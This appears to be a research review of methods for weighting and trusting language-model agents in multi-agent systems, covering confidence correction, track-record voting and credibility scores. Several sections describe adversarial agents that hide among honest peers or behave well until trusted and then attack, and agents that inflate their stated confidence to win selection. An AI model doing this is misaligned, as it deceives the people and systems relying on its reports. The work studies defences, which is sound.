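The bias preserves the ranking of agents by accuracy, so it should damage the calibration of the confidence numbers more than it damages a simple choice between two agents. The theorem also doesn't address deterrence. Armstrong assumes that models don't change their stated confidence in response to the correction, and accepts that faster punishment may be needed if they do.

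### Weaker models that sound surer

The best reason to correct each agent separately comes from BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks. Armstrong took pairs of models in which one had solved a task and the other had failed, and checked how often the more confident model was the one that had solved it. In the May experiments, with 19 models, the rate was only 44.8%, which is worse than chance. MARGIN's correction raised it to 70.9%.

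Armstrong's explanation is that weaker models tend to state higher confidence on problems they can't solve. In a related result, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and found that the weaker models overestimated themselves more.

The reversal doesn't occur on every benchmark, even in code. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, the more confident model was right 59.1% of the time. The May version describes raw confidence as worse than random on three of four benchmarks, but one of those three figures is 55.5%, which is better than random.

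Newer models can show an extreme version of the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three exam answers about happiness to the age and sex of their writers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and stated 88% confidence on average, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and stated 67%. The sum rule would have given DeepSeek V4's vote more weight. Once MARGIN had learned these averages, it would have counted the two votes as roughly 0.23 and 0.94. The study used only three texts, all on one topic, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

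### Calibration when the work changes

To test how well MARGIN adapts, Armstrong let it learn on one set of questions and then switched to another, usually harder set without resetting it. The October revision keeps six of the original eleven switches and compares MARGIN with five other methods that also learn during use. Two track accuracy separately for ten confidence ranges. Two use the model's accuracy over its last 200 answers, one to replace its stated confidence and the other to scale it. The fifth is an online form of Platt scaling, which adjusts its curve slightly after every answer.

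The table shows the ECE after five of the switches, averaged over many orderings of the questions. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain the same problems as HumanEval and MBPP but test the programs more strictly.

| Switch | Raw confidence | MARGIN | Online Platt scaling | Accuracy over last 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 0.668 | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.435 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 0.668 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.404 |
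| School to competition mathematics | 0.262 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| HumanEval to HumanEval+ | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| MBPP to MBPP+ | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.044 |

MARGIN clearly beat all five competing methods after both switches to BigCodeBench. In the sixth test, a switch from science to humanities questions in MMLU, it cut the ECE from 0.187 to 0.029 and clearly beat four of the five methods. In mathematics it clearly beat only online Platt scaling. After the two switches to stricter tests, it had no clear advantage over any of the five.

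Much of MARGIN's lead on BigCodeBench probably comes from its short memory. The benchmark has 148 tasks, so a method that uses the last 200 answers still includes some from HumanEval, the easier set, when the test ends. When Armstrong lowered MARGIN's learning rate to 0.005, which gives it a memory of about 200 answers, its ECE after the switch from HumanEval rose to 0.471, slightly worse than those rivals. The rivals might have done much better with a memory of 25 answers. Armstrong had also recommended the rate of 0.04 in May, based on tests that used these same benchmarks.

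MARGIN's more elaborate parts contributed little. With one band instead of three, the ECE after the switch from HumanEval to BigCodeBench was almost the same (0.130 versus 0.131). Three bands clearly beat one only on MBPP+. Removing the blending made no clear difference on BigCodeBench and improved the ECE on the two stricter tests, from 0.036 to 0.023 and from 0.031 to 0.022.

But MARGIN needed earlier experience. When it started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of the five alternatives had a clearly lower ECE, by 3 to 8 percentage points. MARGIN initially uses every stated confidence unchanged, and these models were overconfident by about 67 points. After 25 answers in a band, 36% of the weight is still on the starting values.

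### Choosing an answer

In the selection experiments, 18 models, mostly from open families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, worked on three programming benchmarks. MARGIN started with no history. Programs counted as the same answer if they behaved the same way when run. Ties were a serious problem for raw confidence, probably because so many models stated the same high number. The figures below score each tie as the average success rate of the tied answers.

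| Benchmark | Tied tasks, raw | Tied tasks, MARGIN | Solved, raw | Solved, MARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 62% | 16% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| MBPP | 60% | 3% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 79% | 1% | 15.1% | 27.9% |

Measured this way, MARGIN gained 9 to 13 points on all three benchmarks. In the main comparison, where the coordinator settled ties by a fixed order of models, it gained 4.3 and 14.0 points on two of the benchmarks and did not clearly improve results on the third. MARGIN therefore helps, but part of its gain comes from breaking ties sensibly, which a group could also do without correcting confidence.

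Raw confidence is also a weak baseline. In the May experiments, MARGIN's vote with stated confidence solved 27.5% of BigCodeBench, while the best single model solved 32.4%. MARGIN beat that model, with 35.0%, only when it replaced stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers, which multiplies the number of model calls. A coordinator doesn't know in advance which model is best, but it would soon find out from the accuracy records that MARGIN keeps.

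All these results assume that the coordinator eventually learns whether every agent was right. This is realistic if the correct answer to a question becomes known, because the coordinator can then mark all the answers. It is less realistic when someone has to run or use an answer to find out whether it works, since a group would normally do that only with the answer it chose. Armstrong simulated this by updating only the model with the highest corrected confidence:

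| Switch | ECE, all answers checked | ECE, only the chosen model checked |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 0.130 | 0.465 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 0.119 | 0.418 |
| MMLU science to humanities | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| School to competition mathematics | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| HumanEval to HumanEval+ | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| MBPP to MBPP+ | 0.031 | 0.049 |

The ECE rose clearly in the first four cases. When a chosen model fails, its factor falls, and the coordinator chooses another model whose factor still reflects the easier questions. Each overrated model has to be chosen and fail repeatedly before its factor is realistic. The five rivals had the same difficulty. After the switch from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, the paper's figures imply that their ECEs were 0.55 to 0.64, worse than MARGIN's 0.465.

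### Gaps in the correction

Both averages start at the middle of the band, so a new agent has a factor of 1 and its stated confidence counts in full. If it claims a confidence of 1.0 on every question and is always wrong, its vote still counts as 0.62 after 10 answers and 0.40 after 20. The blending doesn't help, because all the agent's answers are in one band, which makes $\gamma_{\text{all}}$ the same ratio. The May version tests pulling a new agent's factor towards the average of the existing agents, which reduced new agents' early calibration error by 41% to 44%. This would help less if the new agent were much worse than the others.

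If an agent always states the same confidence, its corrected confidence is its recent accuracy. This removes the advantage of constant exaggeration but doesn't help distinguish the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. Many models are close to this case. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that six of seven small models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the questions they answered in a readable form. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. All these stated confidences fall in MARGIN's top band, which probably explains why the number of bands made so little difference.

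The short memory helps with such agents if hard questions come in a row, because the factor has time to fall, but not if easy and hard questions alternate.

All reports in a band share one factor, so an agent that is modest most of the time can exaggerate when it matters with almost no penalty. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and usually states a confidence of 0.70. Its factor is 0.86, so its vote normally counts as 0.60. If it claims 1.0 on one question, that vote counts as 0.86, while its average stated confidence rises only from 0.70 to 0.71.

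MARGIN never counts a vote against the answer it supports, even when the agent is usually wrong, because neither average in the correction factor can be negative. On a yes/no question, an agent that is right 20% of the time is useful evidence for the opposite answer, and the Nitzan–Paroush log-odds rule would give it a weight of −1.39. MARGIN gives it +0.20. Five such agents that agree have a total weight of 1.0 and outvote one agent that is right 90% of the time. A coordinator could avoid this by putting the corrected values into the log-odds rule, though that rule is sensitive to extreme values.

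Armstrong didn't test agents that deliberately misstate their confidence or that turn hostile after earning trust. The results therefore support using MARGIN to correct honest overconfidence, but they don't show that it defends against manipulation.

### R²-MAD: how a peer did in similar debates

MARGIN evaluates an agent by its recent answers, regardless of topic. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the agent's answers from the past situations most similar to the current one. In its system, R²-MAD, each agent has a memory of earlier debates whose outcomes are known. Before revising its answer, the agent retrieves cases similar to the current debate, based on the question, its own last answer, a summary of the discussion and the level of agreement.

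When the agents are divided, the retrieval favours similar cases in which the agent ended up right. When most agree, it gives more weight to variety, so cases in which the agent ended up wrong are more likely to appear.

The agent then estimates each peer's reliability. Let $s_k$ be the similarity between the peer's current message and its message in past case $k$, and let $z_k$ be 1 if the peer was right in that case and 0 if it was wrong. The estimate is the peer's accuracy weighted by similarity:

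$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k z_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

Suppose three cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the peer was right in the first and third. Its reliability is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. The system marks a peer's answer as "high confidence" above 0.55 and "low confidence" below 0.45, and adds no label in between. The score does not depend on the peer's own claims. The system also adds the retrieved cases to the agent's prompt as examples.

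Jin and colleagues tested groups of three agents on hard mathematics, economics, engineering and TruthfulQA questions. The table shows average accuracy for the three models they studied in the most detail.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over nine separate answers | 59.3% | 70.6% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary debate | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| R²-MAD | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |
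| R²-MAD without confidence labels | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49.0% |
| R²-MAD without past cases in the prompt | 57.6% | 78.2% | 48.4% |

(The paper gives 47.9% for Gemma without labels, but its four separate scores average 49.0%.)

The labels added 1.2 to 2.2 points. With Qwen3, the labels worked as well without the past cases in the prompt as with them. These differences are small for test sets of 134 to 242 questions each, although R²-MAD also beat ordinary debate by about 1.5 points with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini.

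The gains were larger on questions where most agents in the ordinary debate started with a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5, accuracy on such economics questions was 29.4% for R²-MAD and 17.6% for ordinary debate. This comparison may favour R²-MAD, because the questions were selected by how badly ordinary debate started. If R²-MAD drew new first answers, some of its debates on those questions would have started with most agents correct.

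A better test compares R²-MAD with and without labels on the same questions. The labels made agents less likely to abandon a right answer in nine of 12 combinations of model and subject, and more likely to correct a wrong one in nine of the 12. On engineering questions, for example, Qwen2.5 agents abandoned a right answer 25.5% of the time with labels and 41.0% without them.

The three agents in each group were copies of one model with different instructions, such as "theoretical economics expert", so they probably differed little in ability. Agents may therefore have learned more from the labels about which kinds of question the model finds hard than about which peer to trust. Jin and colleagues didn't include a group with one consistently unreliable member, which would have tested the reliability score more directly.

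R²-MAD also needs more computation than MARGIN, whose updates take a few arithmetic operations per answer. R²-MAD took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary debate and used 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tokens, counting the summaries. It also needed a memory built from several hundred debates with known outcomes in each subject. That memory stayed fixed during the tests, so R²-MAD can distinguish between kinds of question but, unlike MARGIN, can't detect that a peer has become less reliable.

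## Weighting agents by track record and ignoring what they claim

MARGIN corrects the confidence an agent states, so an agent can still gain some weight on a particular question by stating a higher number. Stan and Napoletano's Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation (BDA) prevents this by ignoring both the stated confidence and the text of the arguments. It counts which answers each agent supported or opposed, and weights the counts by how often that agent favoured the right answer on earlier questions with checked answers.

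### From a discussion to a count

Three agents first answer a question separately. In each of two further rounds, every agent either proposes an answer, challenges a peer's move or concedes to one. A proposal counts as support for the proposed answer, and a concession counts as support for the peer's answer. A challenge counts against the answer it attacks, so on a question with two possible answers, it counts as support for the other answer.

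An agent's reliability $r_i$ is the share of its moves on the checked questions that favoured the right answer. Stan and Napoletano report that about 25 checked questions are enough, because accuracy with honest agents mostly stayed flat when they used hundreds. That is plausible for spotting adversaries. With one answer counted per question, the reliability estimate for an agent that is right 20% of the time has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the group would rarely mistake that agent for one that is right 65% of the time. But 25 questions can't distinguish an honest agent that is right 68% of the time from another that is right 74% of the time.

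### Why a weight can be negative

If each agent gives one answer to a two-answer question, BDA reduces to the log-odds vote, with each agent's weight, $\ln(\mu_i/(1-\mu_i))$, computed from its estimated reliability $\mu_i$ instead of its stated confidence. A reliability of 0.65 gives a weight of +0.62, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.20 gives −1.39. The agent at 0.20 is more informative than the one at 0.65, provided the group treats each of its answers as evidence for the other option.

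Suppose an honest agent with 65% accuracy says Yes and two adversaries with 20% accuracy say No. A majority vote picks No. Under the log-odds rule, Yes totals 0.62 and No totals −2.77, so Yes wins with an implied probability of 97%. That figure assumes the adversaries err independently, which is unlikely if they work together. If they always give the same answer, the second adds no information, and Yes is 88% likely.

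BDA adjusts the measured reliabilities before using them:

$$\mu_i = b + \kappa\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reliability, so an agent's weight depends on how it compares with its peers. The constants $b$ (a little above 0.5) and $\kappa$ come from the checked questions, and BDA keeps $\mu_i$ between 0.05 and 0.95.

### One honest agent against two adversaries

Stan and Napoletano work through an example in which agents discuss a true claim. Agent 1, an adversary, proposes False and then twice challenges Agent 3, the honest agent. Agent 2, the adversary's ally, also proposes False. Agent 3 proposes True, gives in and proposes False, then returns to True. A majority vote picks False.

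| Agent | $r_i$ | $\mu_i$ | Weight of a single move | Moves for and against True | Log-odds added to True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adversary) | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.55 | 0 and 3 | +1.18 |
| 2 (adversary) | 0.29 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0 and 1 | +0.24 |
| 3 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.75 | +1.12 | 2 and 1 | +0.71 |

The total is 2.12, which gives True a probability of 89%. Two thirds of this comes from the adversaries' attacks on the right answer. Agent 1's three moves add 1.18 instead of 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 because each repeated move adds less than the one before. This happens because BDA allows for error in its estimate of an agent's reliability.

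### Tests with adversaries in one or two seats

The three agents were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. They worked on five datasets: three sets of 500 true-or-false claims, 300 medical research questions from PubMedQA to be answered yes, no or maybe, and 500 four-option questions from MMLU. Stan and Napoletano ran every question three times.

In the attacks, one or two of the three agents were adversaries. Their prompt gave them the right answer and told them to argue for the most defensible alternative, concede to allies and behave like ordinary members. The same agents were adversaries on every question, including the checked ones.

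The simple version of BDA gives each agent a single reliability. The full version learns a table for each agent, $P_i(g' \mid g)$, which records how often its moves favour answer $g'$ when the right answer is $g$. If $c_i(g')$ counts the agent's moves in favour of $g'$, the group picks the answer $g$ with the highest value of

$$\tau \sum_i \sum_{g'} c_i(g')\,\ln P_i(g' \mid g)$$

The factor $\tau$, at most 1, lowers the group's final confidence to account for overlap between an agent's moves on the same question, but it doesn't change which answer wins.

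The table compares both versions with a majority vote and two other methods that use the checked questions. One drops every agent that did no better than chance on those questions and then takes a majority vote. The other, logistic stacking, is a regression trained on the same counts of moves.

| Method | True/false, no adversary | True/false, one | True/false, two | PubMedQA, one | PubMedQA, two | MMLU, one | MMLU, two |
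|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Drop bad agents, then vote | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 59.6% | 57.0% | 76.7% | 68.3% |
| Logistic stacking | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Simple BDA | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% | 60.8% | 47.1% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Full BDA | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% | 74.4% | 84.0% | 75.2% | 72.1% |

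On the true-or-false claims, full BDA did better with two adversaries than with none. This is possible only because the adversaries knew the right answers. With two adversaries, 87% of their first proposals were wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, an agent that deliberately gives the wrong one reveals the right one. A real adversary without an answer key could only argue against its own best guess. Reversing its answer would recover that guess, which is no more useful than an honest agent's answer. The scores above 75.8% therefore depend on the design of the attack. Dropping the bad agents doesn't exploit the adversaries' knowledge of the answers, and it still scored 66.1% with two adversaries, far above the majority vote.

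An adversary can also avoid being wrong too consistently. Stan and Napoletano simulated this on the true-or-false claims by corrupting a share of two agents' moves. When they corrupted 40% of the moves, simple BDA scored 68.4%, its lowest result, and the majority vote scored 59.6%. When they corrupted all of them, simple BDA scored 91.5% and the majority vote 16.3%. The most effective adversary of this kind is right about half the time, so its answers are useless whether the group trusts or reverses them, but against BDA it lowered the group's score by only about 7 points.

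### Where simpler methods did as well or better

Logistic stacking led on MMLU and was level with full BDA against one adversary on the true-or-false claims. Stan and Napoletano attribute the MMLU result to the answer labels. "Yes" means the same thing in every PubMedQA question, so BDA can learn that an adversary favours it, but option B in one MMLU question is unrelated to option B in the next. When they shuffled the PubMedQA labels separately for each question, full BDA against two adversaries fell from 84.0% to 74.0% and lost its lead over stacking.

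Learning a separate reliability for each agent from checked answers seems to matter more than the particular formula. A version of BDA that used one shared reliability for all three agents scored 20.5% on the true-or-false claims with two adversaries, below the majority vote.

With honest agents, the advantages are small. Simple BDA was 1.7 points more accurate than the majority vote on the true-or-false claims, but the vote was slightly more accurate on PubMedQA and MMLU. A method that doesn't use the group was more accurate than either on the claims, at 78.8%. In this method, a language model writes arguments for and against each claim, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, scores them. This requires extra model calls, while BDA needs only arithmetic after the discussion.

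BDA's confidence was far better calibrated than the share of votes the winning answer received, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 against 0.160. But recalibrating the vote share on checked questions cut its ECE to 0.006, so calibration alone is no reason to choose BDA. Recalibration doesn't change which answer wins, so with two adversaries the recalibrated majority vote was still right only 36.9% of the time, even though its ECE was almost zero.

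### Ignoring honest doubt along with false certainty

BDA's result depends only on the counts of moves, so rewriting the recorded confidences can't change it. Stan and Napoletano confirmed this by shuffling the confidences across all 4,500 discussions of true-or-false claims. An adversary that states a confidence of 1.0 on every question gains nothing in the final calculation. But if an exaggerated confidence persuades a peer to concede during the discussion, BDA still counts the concession.

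The drawback is that BDA also ignores an honest agent's doubt. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* distinguishes weights based on a voter's overall accuracy from weights that vary with its confidence in each prediction. Both follow the same log-odds formula, but the confidence-based weights use more information.

Suppose agent A is right 70% of the time and agent B 65% of the time, on two-answer questions. A's track record gives it a weight of 0.85 against B's 0.62, so the group always follows A and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose A is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and honestly says which are which. The group could then follow A when A is sure and B otherwise, and be right 77.5% of the time.

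Ignoring confidence seems to have done little harm with these three models. Their stated confidence averaged about 83%, but they were right 73% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence scored 73.2%, no better than a plain majority vote. That test used raw confidence, so recalibrated confidence might have helped more. An agent's doubt can also affect BDA's result indirectly, when the unsure agent concedes. Stan and Napoletano didn't test a version in which agents could decline to answer.

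### Why the group needs checked answers

A group could try to learn how reliable its agents are without checking any of their answers. The standard approach is to treat the majority's answers as provisionally right and estimate each agent's reliability from how often it agrees with them. The group then recomputes the answers, weighting each agent's vote by its estimated reliability, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

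On two-answer questions, this method can't distinguish an honest group from its mirror image. For example, three agents with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would agree and disagree in exactly the same pattern as three with reliabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 if the right and wrong answers were swapped. Which set of reliabilities the method arrives at depends on its starting point, and if two of three agents are adversaries, the majority's answers are theirs. In one such run by Stan and Napoletano, the method was right 17.5% of the time, while reversing its answers would have made it right 82.5% of the time. Checking even a few answers is enough to tell which set is correct.

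More answer options remove the exact symmetry, but adversaries that coordinate can still mislead the method. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that agreement alone determines the agents' reliabilities if there are at least three options, the agents err independently and at least three of them differ from chance. This holds even if every agent is worse than chance. But adversaries that coordinate don't err independently. In Stan and Napoletano's test on MMLU, with four options and two adversaries, the method without checked answers was right 0.1% of the time and matched the coalition in all 1,500 runs.

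Unless most agents are hostile, unchecked answers can be enough to estimate each agent's reliability. Rozza and colleagues combined nine small models on 1,560 questions, using eight sampled answers per model. Their rule, which allows negative weights, was 76.9% accurate with reliabilities inferred from agreement and 76.2% accurate with reliabilities from checked answers, a difference that could be chance. A plain majority vote scored 63.0%. The rule's confidence averaged 99.1%, which was far too high because the models shared more mistakes than the theory assumes.

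Shared mistakes can distort the weights even when no agent is hostile. In Kohli's tests of highly correlated judges, inferring reliability from agreement was 70.7% accurate on one set of sentence pairs, worse than a majority vote.

### Discussion helps the adversaries

BDA learns from the whole discussion, but under attack it was usually more accurate with the first-round answers alone. Stan and Napoletano tested this by cutting off the discussions after the first round and refitting the method. On the true-or-false claims with two adversaries, accuracy rose from about 73% to 93.3% for simple BDA and from 89.2% to 93.6% for full BDA. Across both versions, all three kinds of question and both numbers of adversaries, BDA was more accurate with only the first-round answers in 11 of 12 comparisons.

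The adversaries' challenges persuade honest agents to change their answers. With one adversary, honest agents switched to its answer 10.9% of the time on the claims, 18.6% on PubMedQA and 2.9% on MMLU. BDA gives those agents a positive weight, so their switches to the wrong answer count in full. It protects the count from an adversary's own votes, but it can't detect when an honest agent has only repeated what the adversary argued.

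Discussion helped little on two-answer questions, even among honest agents. It changed BDA's answer on 353 of the 4,500 claims, correcting 185 and making 168 wrong. For such questions, a group that fears an attack could skip the discussion and use the classical rule, a weighted vote on the agents' separate answers. Discussion helped more on MMLU, where questions have more options, correcting 82 answers and making 51 wrong.

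### Adversaries that change seats or turn late

A track record is useful only if it belongs to the agent that is answering now. Stan and Napoletano simulated two adversaries that took new seats at random on each question. This worsened every seat's record equally, so comparing a seat with the average gave no useful information. Simple BDA, which relies on that comparison, fell to 30.4% when the adversaries were always wrong. Full BDA, which doesn't, scored 81.1%, because each of the three seats was wrong so often that it learned to count a seat's answer as evidence against that answer. When the simulation corrupted only 40% of the adversaries' moves, both versions and the majority vote scored about 56%, with neither version beating the vote.

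An adversary can also answer honestly until the group trusts it, then attack. In tests with two adversaries that answered all the checked questions honestly before attacking, simple BDA scored 17%, compared with 37% for majority vote, because it weighted them by their earlier answers. Its score rose to 45% when a fifth of the checked questions came from after the attack began, and to 72% when all of them did. Full BDA needs more examples of the new behaviour because it has more to learn about each agent. It reached only 26% when a fifth of the checked questions came from after the attack began, but 90% when all of them did.

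In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a different system. They tested groups of agents that included one attacker on common-sense questions and on choosing software tools. Each agent first answered ten questions whose answers were checked, and its trust weight was the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gave a weight of 0.64. The system attached each agent's weight to its messages, and the agents reading them were instructed to base their decisions mainly on the weights.

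The table shows how often the attacker made an honest agent abandon a right answer, on questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker.

| Model | No trust weights | Fixed weights, attacker always hostile | Fixed weights, attacker honest at first | The same attacker, with later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
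| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed weights worked well against an attacker that was hostile from the start but backfired badly against one that waited until after the initial test. In the last column, the system also checked a random 20% of later questions and updated the weights. That undid much of the damage, but with three of the five models the attacker still did better than it would have without trust weights. Abedini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which questions made up the initial test, which they call the worst case. Spreading the checked questions unpredictably through ordinary work would make it harder for an attacker to know when to attack.

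Regular checks therefore matter more than a long initial test. Stan and Napoletano suggest watching for changes in an agent's fitted table. The change was more than twice the normal variation when a fifth of the newly checked questions came from after the turn, but barely visible when only a tenth did.

### Credibility scores that depend on a judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, update an agent's standing after every question. Each agent starts with the same credibility score $C_i$, for example 0.5. After the group answers, it receives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 for the quality of its final answer, and each agent's score changes according to its contribution $s_i$ to that answer:

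$$C_i \leftarrow C_i\,(1 + \eta\, s_i\, r)$$

The learning rate is $\eta$. An agent that contributed a lot to a wrong answer loses the most. BDA, by contrast, checks each agent's moves against the right answer, regardless of what the group decided.

The paper describes two ways to measure an agent's contribution. If the agents don't communicate, the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, can be used. It is the average change in the reward when the agent's answer is added to those of its peers, over every possible order of adding them. If the agents do communicate, removing one would change what the others wrote, so a language model instead reads the messages and the final answer and estimates how much each agent contributed. The agents never see these estimates.

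The printed examples don't quite follow the formula, but they match it if $s_i$ is the contribution minus the average (0.2 for five agents) and $\eta$ is about 0.1. In one example, where the group's answer is wrong, two agents with contributions of 0.4 lose 2% of their scores, two with contributions of zero gain 2%, and the fifth, at 0.2, stays the same. At that rate, an agent loses half its score after about 34 such answers. The score never becomes negative, so a persistent adversary's influence shrinks towards zero, but its answers never count as evidence for the opposite answer.

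The main tests used five agents, two honest and three adversarial, built on small open models. A coordinating model read their answers and wrote the final one, with or without the credibility scores. With Qwen2.5 7B and random links between agents, the scores raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.5% on school mathematics and from 17.5% to 43.0% on MMLU questions about mathematics and statistics. Accuracy also rose in nearly all the other combinations, but in one, with Mistral 7B on open research questions, it fell by 7 points.

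The results are weaker against other baselines. On school mathematics, a plain majority vote beat credibility scoring even though most of the agents were adversaries, partly because the adversaries sometimes gave the right answer. In another test on MMLU, credibility scoring stayed near 31% accuracy with one to four adversaries. The alternatives never passed 24%, but guessing among four options would score 25%.

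Credibility scoring depends heavily on the judge. In the main tests, the judge was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes failed to return a score for each agent. On programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that didn't work, even though it received a reference solution and test functions, and credibility scoring brought no improvement.

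A judge that reads the whole discussion also reads the adversaries' arguments, and it might give a persuasive adversary credit it doesn't deserve. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test this, because their adversaries followed simple instructions to insert subtle errors. Where right answers are available, checking each agent's own answer avoids the problem and takes less computation. A judge is more useful for open-ended questions, which have no answer key and which BDA can't handle. But Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is good enough to score the agents reliably, the group might do better by having it answer the question.

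## Agents that inflate their confidence to gain influence

Overconfidence can be an honest mistake, but an agent with perfectly calibrated beliefs may also overstate its confidence on purpose if the group chooses answers by stated confidence. Better calibration training doesn't remove this motive, because the agent already knows how likely it is to be right and gains by reporting higher confidence.

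*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats inflated confidence as an incentive problem. In its setting, each agent prepares an answer and states the probability that the answer is right. A coordinator then uses only the few answers with the highest stated probabilities. ConfMAD's last step, which follows the most confident agent, is the simplest rule of this kind.

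### Why lying pays near a cutoff

Suppose the coordinator rewards agents using the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. An agent that believes its answer is right with probability $q$ and reports $r$ earns $\eta\,(1-(r-y)^2)$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. Overstating its confidence by $d$ lowers the agent's expected reward by $\eta d^2$.

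Now suppose the coordinator would pass over the agent at $q$ but select it at $q+d$, and selection is worth $b$ to the agent. Its expected gain from lying is

$$b - \eta d^2$$

so lying pays whenever $b > \eta d^2$, or $d < \sqrt{b/\eta}$. With $b = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, any overstatement up to about 0.31 pays. An agent that is 50% sure would profit from claiming 80% if that got it selected.

The agent gains the full benefit as soon as it crosses the cutoff, while the penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the lie's size. A larger penalty therefore narrows the range of profitable lies but never eliminates it. In this example, $\eta = 10$ cuts the range to 0.1, and $\eta = 1{,}000$ cuts it to 0.01.

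A single lie within a narrow range does little harm, because the agent it displaces is only slightly more likely to be right than the agent that lied. The harm is greater if the reward for being selected is large compared with the penalty, or if peers start exaggerating too.

### How much language models exaggerated

Zhou and colleagues measured this on 200 web-search queries. Six agents (two copies each of Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) worked on each query, and the coordinator selected two of the six agents. The researchers fixed each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under three conditions. The last column covers only agents that started below the cutoff.

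| Reward described to the agent | Average rise, compared with no reward | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Selection | 0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection, with a Brier penalty | 0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Simply asking the agents again changed their confidence by 0.185 on average, up or down. With the Brier penalty, the average change was only slightly larger, yet about half of the agents below the cutoff still crossed it. The average change in confidence can therefore look harmless even when the coordinator's choice changes completely.

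The penalty was also too weak to deter an agent that maximized its payoff, though some of the models held back anyway. In the paper's settings for these queries, selection is worth 1 and $\eta$ is 1, so an agent gains from any lie that gets it selected, even one that raises its reported confidence from 0 to nearly 1.

When nearly every agent exaggerates, most of them gain nothing, because the coordinator still selects only two, and it can no longer tell which two are best. In a simulation, a program chose the report that would earn each agent the most reward. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, neither selected agent had a relevant document on 65% of queries, compared with 46% when reports were almost perfectly honest.

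In the same simulation, good calibration didn't prevent exaggeration. DeepSeek's initial confidence had by far the best Brier score of the three models (0.138, against more than 0.5 for both Qwen models), but under the Brier penalty its reports differed most from its beliefs, by 0.668 on average. The program chose the reports, and the misreport that benefits an agent most depends on how far the agent starts from the cutoff, so this difference isn't evidence that DeepSeek is more dishonest.

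### A payment that makes honesty pay

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment called audited pivot scoring, which has four parts:

1. The coordinator subtracts the value of selection from the agent's payment, so that selection itself brings no profit.
2. It checks each answer with a fixed probability, such as 30%, whether or not it selected that answer. It divides any reward based on a check by the same probability, so the average reward is what it would be if the coordinator checked everything.
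3. It charges a selected agent for the value that its selection takes away from its peers. If there is only one place, the charge equals the highest confidence among the agents left out. In return, the selected agent earns 1 if its answer is right.
4. It adds the Brier reward.

When only one agent can be selected, a selected agent that believes it is right with probability $q$ expects to gain $q$ from the third part and loses $p$, the best rival's report. Its expected net gain from selection is $q - p$, which is positive only if the agent believes it is more likely to be right than the rival claims to be. Honest bidding is the best strategy for the same reason in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

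Suppose an agent is 50% sure, its best rival reports 0.6, selection is worth 0.1 and $\eta = 1$. The agent can report 0.5 honestly and lose, or claim 0.61 and win. Its expected payoffs are:

| Scheme | Honest report | Claim of 0.61 | Gain from lying |
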